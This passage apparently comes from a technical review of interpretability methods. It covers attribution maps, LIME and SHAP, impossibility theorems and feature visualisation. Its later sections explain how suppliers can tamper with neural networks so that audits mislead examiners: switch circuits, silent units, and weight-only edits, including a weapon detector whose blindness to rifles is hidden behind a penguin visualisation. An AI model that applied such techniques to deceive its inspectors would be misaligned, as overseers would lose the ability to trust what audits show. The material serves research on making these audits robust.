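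They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. Suppose the bank also records tax, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals zero, so the bank can add any multiple of that expression to its formula without changing a decision. If the multiple is 1,000, the gradient for gender, income and tax becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender seems negligible.

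As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. No applicant's income changes without the tax changing too. Removing the impossible direction from the bank's gradient leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), whether or not the bank has doctored the formula, so gender again has by far the largest component.

They also altered image classifiers so that the maps showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2 percent. The remedy largely undid this, and the corrected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even for someone who knew about the correction. But finding the directions in which photographs vary is much harder than noticing a flat tax. Finding them took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and remained an open challenge for ImageNet.

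### Methods that query unnatural inputs

LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, can explain a model without access to its weights or gradients. They take one case, such as a defendant's record, make many copies with some of the values changed, and record the model's output for each copy. They then fit a weighted sum to these outputs, and the weights in that sum are the attributions.

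The changed copies are often unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, plotted LIME's copies next to the real records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and found the two groups easy to tell apart. A classifier can therefore treat real people one way and the copies another, and the explanation will mostly reflect how it treats the copies. The researchers demonstrated this with classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or, in a set of loan records, by gender. They report that the explanations looked innocuous and pointed to features unrelated to race or gender.

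These classifiers rely on the same freedom as the altered networks of Anders and colleagues. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. A cruder check is to count the classifier's decisions for each group, because only the explanation hides the rule. If a classifier sorts real defendants by race, the counts will show it.

### What some attributions cannot guarantee

Particular methods might fail for particular reasons that a better method could avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a whole family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods compare an input with a baseline, which may be a black image or the training data as a whole, and they have two properties:

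- Completeness means that the attributions of all features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Users of such methods often want to know what would happen if one feature changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The theorem covers changes of up to some amount δ in a feature. It assumes, first, that the feature can take values outside that range and that some of the baseline lies outside it. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

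Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has within the range. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the guaranteed rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours cannot add up to more than 1, the total a coin flip achieves by being right half the time for each behaviour.

A model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps rising beyond it. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway along, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Both have an attribution of 1, but a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

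Like the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues about a unit's strongest input, this result concerns what can be guaranteed for every model in a class, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could reveal how raising a feature's value changes the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, although that test was severe because it treated single pixels as features, while people usually read a map by regions.

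Several things remain possible. If the model is a plain weighted sum, most methods recover it correctly. For a small enough change, the gradient distinguishes perfectly between a feature that matters and one that hardly does, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients offer no such guarantee even then. For larger changes one can query the model repeatedly. Suppose that its output never changes faster than L times the change in a feature, and that the question is whether a change of up to δ can move the output by ε. After n random queries, the chance of catching a sensitive model is at least

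1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never accuses a model whose output does not change. With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries give a chance of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that they don't clearly suggest what to do next, but this overlooks this result. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and it recommends attributions to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rely on different features of a correlated pair, such as income and tax. A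 ranking that is faithful to each model will then change from one model to the next, unless it leaves the pair unordered.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

The experiments on manipulation used image classifiers such as VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, whose designs date from 2017 or earlier. Their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a current model's maps would fail. The arguments about curvature and about directions that the data do not constrain are more general, but they may apply differently to newer architectures.

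*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) examines one such difference. Gradient maps are more robust when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights have little effect. In vision transformers, which weigh the parts of an image against one another in a step called attention, the robustness of the maps depends instead on how widely the attention is spread. Changing the attention formula made flatness help in these models too.

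Attribution methods still do not guarantee stability by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes gradient attributions as intrinsically fragile. It lists two goals for future research: methods that strictly limit how fast a map can change as the image changes, and certificates that alterations smaller than a certain size cannot change an image's map by more than a stated amount.

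*RoSHAP* (2026) deals with ordinary variation by treating an attribution as a random quantity. To filter out chance results, it repeats the analysis on resampled data and favours features that are consistently strong. This does not protect against a manipulated network, whose maps can be wrong in the same way every time.

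## What a unit's strongest input says about its other responses

An attribution map concerns a single image, but people use a feature visualisation to judge how a unit behaves in general. Someone who sees a curve in the feature visualisation of unit 3b:379 will expect the unit to respond to the rim of a cup and ignore a brick wall. They are predicting the unit's other responses from its strongest input. Geirhos and colleagues worked out mathematically when such predictions are guaranteed to hold, and found that they almost never are.

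### Predicting a function from its extremes

In this setting, a unit is a function f that takes an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation, also between 0 and 1. The reader receives the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations, and must predict f(x) for a new image x. The reader may use any rule, including a formula, a program or a person's judgement.

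This setting favours feature visualisation because the reader receives the true extremes, whereas a real search may stop at a local peak. If the reader still cannot predict the unit's other responses, a better search will not help.

The reader might hope to predict f(x) exactly, or within some margin, or at least to tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The last is roughly what people want to know when they ask whether a photograph will excite a unit.

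One safe guess is always available. If the reader answers with the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, the error can never exceed half the range:

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This guess uses only the two activations, not the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a better guess for general neural networks.

### Two functions with the same extremes

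The proof needs only images with a single pixel, so that an input is one number x between 0 and 1. Here are two possible units:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

The first stays near 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to nearly 1 by x = 0.5 and then flattens. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the reader receives the same information about each and has to make the same prediction, g(x), for both. At x = 0.5 the functions differ by 0.98, and

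0.98 = |f₁(0.5) − f₂(0.5)| ≤ |f₁(0.5) − g(0.5)| + |g(0.5) − f₂(0.5)|

At least one term on the right must be 0.49 or more, so the rule is wrong by almost half the range for at least one of the two units. Geirhos and colleagues make the flat stretches completely flat, which brings the error to exactly half the range, though several inputs then share the minimum or the maximum. The same pair shows that the reader can't even reliably tell whether a response is closer to the unit's minimum or its maximum. At x = 0.5 one unit is close to its minimum and the other is close to its maximum, but the reader has to give the same answer for both.

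The theorem concerns the error at the worst input. It could not show that a prediction fails everywhere, because a continuous function takes every value between its extremes and so matches the midpoint guess somewhere. But the two functions differ by 0.49 on average over all x, so any prediction has an average error of about a quarter of the range for at least one of them.

Neither function is exotic. A network with a single ReLU can compute both:

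f₁(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The two units have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Knowing that the network fits its training data as well as possible doesn't help to tell them apart. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has the label 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise, then f₁ has the smallest average squared error. If the probability is f₂(x) instead, f₂ is the best fit. The reader would have to know something about the data to choose between the two units.

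### What the reader would need to know in advance

Knowing more about the function a unit computes can rule out some of the other functions that share its strongest input. Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly strong assumptions about the function to see which would be enough to predict the unit's other responses from that input.

| What the reader knows about f | Error that no rule can exclude | Can the reader tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
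|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range | No |
| It is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It is a neural network that fits its data as well as possible | Half the range | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | Half the range | No |
| It only rises or only falls | Half the range | No |
| It is convex | At least a quarter of the range | No |
| It has a known Lipschitz constant L | Half the range, unless L is small | Only if L is small |
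| It is an affine function of several variables | Half the range for some positions of the extremes | No |
| It is an affine function of one variable | None | Yes |
| It is constant | None | Yes |

A "no" in this table means that for every function in the class, apart from a few special cases, there is another with the same extremes that the reader's rule gets wrong. The special cases are more common for affine functions. No theorem could show that a rule fails for all functions, because a rule can always return one function with the right extremes and be correct for that function.

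Both f₁ and f₂ rise throughout and consist of two straight pieces, so they already account for the rows on straight pieces and on functions that only rise or only fall.

A convex function is bowl-shaped, so its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. If the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1, the graph cannot rise above the diagonal, which excludes f₂. But the diagonal and a function that stays near 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs are both convex. They differ by half the range at x = 0.5, so every rule errs by at least a quarter of the range on one of them. If the second function stays near 0 until x = 0.9, the two differ by about 0.9 there, and the unavoidable error rises to about 0.45. In the worst case, knowing that a function is convex helps the reader very little.

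If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Both f₁ and f₂ have a constant of 1.98, so a reader who knows only that L is at most 2 cannot exclude either. With L = 1.2, a function that starts at 0 and must reach 1 has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5. A guess in the middle of the permitted range is never wrong by more than 0.1 at any input, and the reader can tell whether the output is closer to 0 or 1 except when x is between about 0.42 and 0.58. With L = 1, the function must be a straight line.

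The unit's response must therefore rise from its minimum to its maximum almost as slowly as possible, and the reader has to know that it does. Both conditions are hard to meet in a real network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes tight upper bounds on L as far from straightforward to compute. The simplest bound is the product of the individual layers' constants, which already reaches about a million if each of 20 layers can at most double a difference. Measuring slopes on a sample of images gives only a lower bound, because the response may be steeper at inputs outside the sample.

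A small L is also associated with resistance to small adversarial changes in the input, so Geirhos and colleagues tested a network trained to resist them. They could still manipulate its feature visualisations.

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, and its two extremes determine it. With two inputs, the extremes may not determine it. For example, if the minimum on the unit square is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both fit, but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. If the extremes are at neighbouring corners, such as a minimum at (0, 0) and a maximum at (1, 0), they do determine the function, because it cannot depend on x₂.

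Geirhos and colleagues add that this failure arises because the inputs are confined to a box, and that regularisation could remove it. For example, Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values. With that penalty, the best input for an affine unit is the one that maximises w·x + b − λ‖x‖², which is w/(2λ) if this point lies inside the box. This input is a scaled copy of the weights, so a reader who knows λ can recover w from the picture, and then b from the activation. The reader can therefore learn more about an affine unit from a regularised feature visualisation than from the true maximum. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the units of a deep network. Other assumptions missing from the table might also allow better predictions.

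### Ten examples instead of one

Dataset examples show the reader a unit's response at more points, all of them real images. Geirhos and colleagues still expect their argument to apply to dataset examples, but they sketch the extension without fully proving it. Two piecewise linear functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even quite close to those peaks.

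A top-10 list also shows that no other image in the dataset activates the unit more strongly than the tenth. If the tenth image has an activation of 0.9, every remaining image has an activation between the minimum and 0.9. The list therefore leaves most of the unit's range possible for nearly every image in the dataset.

A similar result holds for explanations of single decisions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that was possible before. They prove, for models of tabular data, that gradients are uninformative in this sense if the model may be any differentiable function, because one can change the function in a tiny region around the explained case without changing its other predictions. Any finite number of such explanations are also uninformative. Gradients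 become informative once there is a limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some functions improbable, even if they cannot rule them out.

### Whether training produces the awkward functions

That open question also matters for feature visualisation. A theorem about every possible network doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces units that are hard to predict from their strongest input. If such units were very rare, a researcher could accept the occasional failure.

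Geirhos and colleagues respond to this objection to their theorem by arguing that their counterexamples are very simple functions, rather than contrived ones that training would never find, and that each belongs to a large family of functions with the same property. They accept that the training data may affect how likely the counterexamples are, but leave open how likely that is. Answering that would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, which would mean solving some large open problems in learning theory.

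Research on training gives partial support to both sides. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples. They found a bias towards functions with short descriptions, strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complicated functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews several notions of simplicity and finds a common theme, that practical networks tend to compute functions much simpler than the most complicated ones their architecture permits.

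Such a bias makes wildly irregular units unlikely, but f₁ and f₂ are not irregular. Each is the other rotated by 180 degrees, and their formulas are about equally long. A preference for simplicity alone would suggest a straight line between the extremes, which is wrong by 0.49 at x = 0.5 for both functions. Only the data can favour one function over the other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) argues that as the training set grows, a network moves from simple shortcuts to more complex features whenever the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity. Neural networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. The same architecture can thus learn different features from a small dataset and a large one.

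Measurements on a trained network are more direct. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, took an ordinary ResNet-50 and set the activation of one channel at a time to zero. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They then calculated how much of each channel's total effect came from the images that activate it most.

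| Images, in order of activation | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 has more than eight times the effect of an average image, so the top of the ranking is a reasonable place to start. But more than two thirds of the effect comes from images outside the top tenth, and Oikarinen and Weng report that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different from the strongest ones and that nobody can reliably predict them from those. One channel responded strongly to snow and skiing but more weakly to dog-like animals, so someone who saw only its top images would have been badly wrong about it. Another responded to birds throughout, with different kinds of bird at different levels of activation, so its top images would have given a roughly correct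 account.

Feature visualisation can also work on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts brain responses. For the fusiform face area, a brain region known to respond to faces, searches repeatedly produced face-like images. However, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so even here the single strongest input was an imperfect guide to what the region responds to. The paper also warns against inferring what a region "really encodes" from these extreme patterns.

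People can also use feature visualisations to predict better than chance which of two photographs excites a unit, at least when the photographs are extreme cases. Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict with their theorem, because a person's way of interpreting the visualisations may happen to suit a particular unit f but would give wrong predictions for another possible unit f′ with the same extremes. They say that success on f comes with failure on f′, and that an observer currently can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

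This problem arises only if units like f′ occur in practice. If training produced a hundred units like f for each one like f′, the problem would matter little to the observer on average. An auditor would still have reason to worry, because a supplier can deliberately choose a unit like f′.

The theorem also concerns a reader who knows only the extremes. Cammarata and colleagues measured how curve detectors respond to drawings of many orientations and radii, which gave them information about the responses between the extremes. The theorem does not count against predictions based on such measurements.

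### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should find the simpler units of a real network easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using human interpretability scores from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). A unit's score is the share of correct answers people gave when they used feature visualisations to help them choose which of two photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would give 0.5.

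To measure how linear a unit is, Geirhos and colleagues ran activation maximisation for 512 steps from each of the 20 photographs that activate it most, and computed the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. For a perfectly linear unit, the gradient always points the same way, so all the angles are zero. The angles grow as the unit becomes less linear.

Over the first few steps, units with smaller angles tended to have higher human scores, with a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. Including later steps weakened the correlation.

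They also tried a global measure, the average distance of the search path from the straight line between the starting photograph and the finished visualisation. It showed no relation to the scores (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86).

Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, with good reason. A rank correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. They examined many path lengths and the result is strongest at the beginning of the path, so the p-value for that part overstates the strength of the finding. The theorems also don't strictly imply the finding, because even a perfectly affine unit can be unpredictable from its extremes when it has several inputs, and every unit in an image classifier has thousands. The result does fit the general idea that simpler units are easier to interpret. A more telling experiment would be to train networks for greater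 linearity and see whether people's scores improve.

### Describing more than the maximum

Geirhos and colleagues' other suggestion is to depart from activation maximisation altogether. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do so by describing a unit through a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among natural images, and s(x) the unit's activation on it. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

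q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β grows with the chosen level and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 this is the ordinary distribution of natural images. As β rises, images that excite the unit become more common, but no threshold cuts the weaker ones off. Zhou and colleagues draw sample images from q with a generative model and have tried the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model.

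In principle such a distribution holds far more information than a maximum. Rearranging the formula gives

s(x) = (log q(x) − log p(x) + log Z) / β

so someone who knew p, q, β and Z exactly could compute the unit's activation on every natural image. A viewer sees only a handful of samples, however, and many different functions are compatible with those. The samples also depend on how well the generative model represents natural images, which brings back the difficulty of telling the unit's contribution from the generator's.

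## Feature visualisations that change while the network's behaviour does not

Training can produce a unit whose strongest input is a poor guide to its other responses, but a supplier who wants to mislead an auditor can also build one deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to photographs of feathers but has a donut as its feature visualisation, and they altered two well-known image classifiers in a similar way. Bareeva and colleagues later changed feature visualisations without adding anything to the network. All these manipulations depend on the difference between photographs and the synthetic images that the search for a visualisation passes through.

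### Where the search goes and photographs do not

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers looks like static. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible images, and the network's accuracy depends only on its responses to them. Activation maximisation starts from static and changes the image step by step. The unit's responses to the images along the way can be almost anything without affecting how the network classifies photographs.

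This freedom would be difficult to exploit if the two kinds of image were hard to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images taken at various stages of a search. It was right 99.49% of the time when tested on searches for units not used in its training.

They also proved that if the images in a search never coincide with natural images, then for any two units D and F whose activations have an upper limit, there is a network that responds exactly like D throughout the search and exactly like F on natural images. The proof covers any search procedure, so a better one does not help as long as its images remain distinguishable from natural ones. But the theorem only establishes that such a network exists, and the network might be large or look odd to anyone who inspects it.

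### A switch between two signals

The proof works by constructing a switch. Let x be the activation of a donut unit and y the activation of a feather unit. Let z be the small classifier's verdict on the image, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a search image. A new unit then computes

A = max(0, x − kz) + max(0, y + kz − k)

where k is a constant at least as large as x and y can ever be. Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU, so the formula uses only operations that the network already performs. With x = 7, y = 3 and k = 10, it gives:

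| Image | z | max(0, x − kz) | max(0, y + kz − k) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search image | 0 | max(0, 7) = 7 | max(0, −7) = 0 | 7 |
| Photograph | 1 | max(0, −3) = 0 | max(0, 3) = 3 | 3 |

The new unit repeats the feather unit's activation on a photograph, without responding to donuts, and repeats the donut unit's activation during a search. The constant k must be large enough to push the unwanted signal below zero, where the ReLU removes it. If k were 5, part of the donut signal would get through and the photograph would give 2 + 3 = 5.

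The switch also determines the direction of the search. While z is 0, small changes to the pixels leave the feather term at zero, so the derivative of A equals the derivative of the donut unit. The search therefore takes the same steps as it would when visualising the donut unit.

Geirhos and colleagues put a copy of this switch on every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1. In one version, each unit showed the visualisation of the unit 100 places away. In another, units showed pictures unrelated to the network's task, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, and top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. This small loss occurs because the classifier sometimes mistakes a photograph for a search image, and the units then pass on the wrong signals.

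Testing the altered network on unfamiliar photographs would not have revealed the change either. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, it gave the same answer as the original network for 9,952 of 10,000 photographs. On NINCO, whose photographs show none of the ImageNet classes, the two networks agreed on 5,797 of 5,878. Only someone who also had the original network could detect the few disagreements.

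### Components that stay silent on photographs

The switch needs a classifier to recognise a search. Geirhos and colleagues' other method does without one, because a search usually drives a unit's activation far above anything that photographs produce. An added component with a high enough threshold will output zero for every photograph and respond only during a search. If y is the original activation and Δy the output of the added component, the next layer receives

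ȳ = y + Δy

For a photograph, Δy is zero, so everything the network computes afterwards is unchanged. During the search for a feature visualisation, Δy becomes large and determines the picture. Geirhos and colleagues call components that behave this way silent units.

Adding silent units to a ResNet-50 made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same feature visualisation. The network's accuracy did not change, and its predictions on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO were all identical to the original network's. The method also worked on an earlier layer, and on two layers at once. Starting the search for a visualisation from a photograph instead of noise did not change the result. A photograph does not trigger the silent units at first, but the search presumably soon raises the activation enough to trigger them.

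Silent units rely on feature visualisations producing higher activations than photographs do, and this gap is smaller in some networks. Geirhos and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For some of its units, a few photographs produced higher activations than the feature visualisation did. The added components therefore had to respond to some photographs as well, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. The method still made the visualisations across the layer nearly identical.

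Robust training offers even less protection against the switch. The classifier that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on InceptionV1's search images also distinguished the robust network's search images from photographs with 99.19% accuracy. Photographs and search images produced more similar activations in the robust network, but the images themselves looked as different as before.

### Finding the added parts

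Both methods add components to the network that an examiner can look for. Feature visualisation requires access to the weights, so anyone who can produce the pictures can also list the layers and connections. Bareeva and colleagues point out that additions are especially noticeable in a standard design such as InceptionV1 or ResNet-50, which an examiner can compare with the published architecture. The InceptionV1 altered to show the Mona Lisa needed a filter as large as the whole input image, whereas ordinary filters are a few pixels wide. The filter's weights were a scaled copy of the painting, so displaying them would reveal it.

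The switch leaves other traces, because the original feather and donut units are still in the network and their visualisations are still correct. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but reply that one misleading unit is enough to show that a unit's visualisation cannot be trusted. They leave it to future work to build a network in which every unit's visualisation misleads. But the original units are still useful to an examiner, because visualising every unit and tracing the connections would reveal a feather unit feeding into a unit that supposedly detects donuts.

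Inspection is harder when the supplier designed the architecture, because there is no published version to compare it with. The examiner could still run a large set of photographs through the network and list the units that never respond. But ordinary training can also leave units inactive, so an inactive unit is a reason to look closer but does not prove tampering.

### Whether anyone would do this

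All these manipulations require someone to have altered the network. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the audit scenario "may rarely be plausible", but argue that the reliability of an interpretability method should not depend on assuming good intentions. They present the manipulations mainly as a proof of concept. The manipulations show that a network's response to photographs can be entirely separate from what its feature visualisations show, so researchers have reason to check whether something similar happens in networks that nobody has altered.

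The problem also arises outside formal audits, because a team that downloads trained weights from elsewhere depends on the supplier's honesty as much as an auditor does.

Geirhos and colleagues also consider whether publishing these methods helps dishonest suppliers. They judge the risk to be lower when the methods are public, because an examiner who takes feature visualisations at face value is much easier to fool.

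### Changing the picture without adding parts

Careful inspection of the architecture can reveal manipulations that add components, but not the one Bareeva and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They changed only the values of existing weights, so the altered network had the same layers and connections as the original.

Researchers gave the "wolf spider" unit in a ResNet-50 a feature visualisation resembling a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. To check that the unit still recognised wolf spiders, they measured how often it responds more strongly to a photograph of a wolf spider than to one of something else. This figure, the AUROC, was 1.00 before and after the manipulation.

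The false picture had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. Bareeva and colleagues measured its resemblance to the Dalmatian photograph with CLIP, a network that can compare images. The similarity score rose from 0.53 to 0.69, where identical images score 1. Even this partial copy may be enough to mislead an auditor, since feature visualisations rarely look like photographs and this one no longer suggested a spider.

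They obtained similar results for the first ten units of the network's output layer. Altering one unit left the visualisations of others nearly unchanged, so an examiner could not rely on those visualisations to detect the manipulation. Of the ten other units they checked after altering the wolf-spider unit, the hammerhead-shark unit had the visualisations that changed most. Its new pictures had an average similarity of 0.82 to an original one, compared with 0.95 among pictures from the unaltered network.

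The method also worked on a vision transformer, ViT-L/32, where the visualisation for "broccoli" changed to a rocky scene with shapes like sea lions. Accuracy fell from 76.97% to 76.06%. CLIP rated the new pictures closer to a description of sea lions and further from one of broccoli, but the evidence is weaker for this model because the pictures' similarity to the chosen photograph did not rise (0.51 before, 0.50 after).

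| Manipulation | Network | Visualisations changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Added parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | InceptionV1 | Whole last layer | 69.146% | 68.744% | Yes |
| Silent units | ResNet-50 | One layer of 512 units | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Silent units | Robust ResNet-50 | One layer | 63.924% | 63.784% | Yes |
| Changed weights only | ResNet-50 | One unit | 76.13% | 75.13% | No |
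| Changed weights only | ViT-L/32 | One unit | 76.97% | 76.06% | No |

Changing one picture without adding parts to the network lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, while the switch changed the pictures for a whole layer and lowered accuracy by less than half as much. Bareeva and colleagues themselves expect the switch to reproduce a chosen image more exactly. But a one-point loss will rarely alert an auditor. The auditor could notice it in a public network by looking up the usual accuracy, but has no such figure for a supplier's own network.

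Pushing harder for the false picture exposed the manipulation by lowering the ResNet-50's accuracy. When accuracy fell to 71.52%, the picture's similarity to the Dalmatian rose to 0.72. At an accuracy of 66.58%, the similarity fell back to 0.66, and in a network that had lost nearly all its accuracy, the picture was no more like the Dalmatian than the original had been. The manipulation therefore works best in a range where the network still performs well.

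### Larger networks and a hidden fault

Bareeva and colleagues also tested whether a network's size affects how well this manipulation works. They built 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers of different widths and depths and tried to make the feature visualisation of each one's "cat" unit show a goldfish. The smallest network lost about 51 percentage points of accuracy. The largest, with 19 layers instead of 11 and eight times the width, lost about 2 points, and its visualisation came much closer to the target picture. Greater width helped the manipulation most, while added depth did not always bring the visualisation closer to the target.

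Their explanation is that a network has to memorise the false picture while keeping its ordinary abilities, and a larger network has more capacity for both. If this holds generally, large models will be easier to manipulate than small ones. However, the test covers only one family of convolutional networks and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the false pictures were much less exact in networks that take full-size photographs.

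The weapon detector used a larger network, CLIP, to process its images. It classified every assault rifle as harmless both before and after the manipulation, which hid this fault by making the visualisation of the detector's rifle unit show a penguin. The detector recognised 99.30% of other weapons before the change and 98.04% afterwards. The similarity between the rifle unit's visualisation and the chosen penguin photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88, although the visualisation showed a different penguin of the same species.

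The manipulation made the rifle unit respond slightly to penguins, the animal in its false visualisation. Its AUROC for penguins rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.62, though it still separated rifles from other images perfectly. An examiner who suspects a visualisation can test the unit on photographs of whatever the visualisation shows. A unit that really detects penguins should respond to them far more strongly than this one did.

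### When the unit itself has changed

A new picture is misleading only if the unit still responds to what it did before. If the altered wolf-spider unit had become a Dalmatian detector, a picture of a Dalmatian would be accurate. Bareeva and colleagues raise this problem about the method in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024), which also adds no parts to the network and changes dataset examples along with the synthetic images. That method is designed to preserve the network's final answers, but the units inside may no longer respond as they did. In Bareeva and colleagues' own comparison on the ResNet-50, the method reduced accuracy to 69.03% or lower.

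Their AUROC measurements are a better check, but still limited. An AUROC of 1.00 means that the unit ranks wolf spiders above everything else. It does not measure how the unit ranks the other photographs, so the unit's weaker responses could change a good deal without lowering the score. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the network's internal workings needs a fuller analysis.

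### Changing the visualisation method

An examiner can also change how the visualisations are generated. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that silent units might not work if the search stops at a moderate activation, because the added components respond only to very high ones. In their tests, switching off the random shifts, rotations and rescalings normally used in a search did not help. The visualisations looked substantially different, but the classifier that controls the switch still recognised them with the same accuracy.

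Bareeva and colleagues tested their altered vision transformer with MACO, a newer method that restricts how the search may change the image. The pictures it produced for the broccoli unit still matched a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli. The researchers had not prepared the network specifically for MACO, so the manipulation carried over from one visualisation method to another.

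An examiner can also vary the starting point of the search. Bareeva and colleagues assume that the supplier roughly knows where the search will begin, which is usually realistic because standard software starts from random noise centred on zero. Their proof that the search will reach the false picture applies only to plain gradient ascent without regularisation that begins in the expected region. A search that begins elsewhere might not reach the false picture, although the silent units still worked when the search started from a photograph.

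Geirhos and colleagues expect this contest to continue. They accept that a known manipulation is easy to detect, and that an updated visualisation method could probably get round any fixed manipulation. But a supplier who knows about the update can then design a new one. Research on adversarial images went through the same cycle, and that field now largely agrees that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works. By that standard, exposing today's manipulated networks is not enough to show that a visualisation method is reliable.

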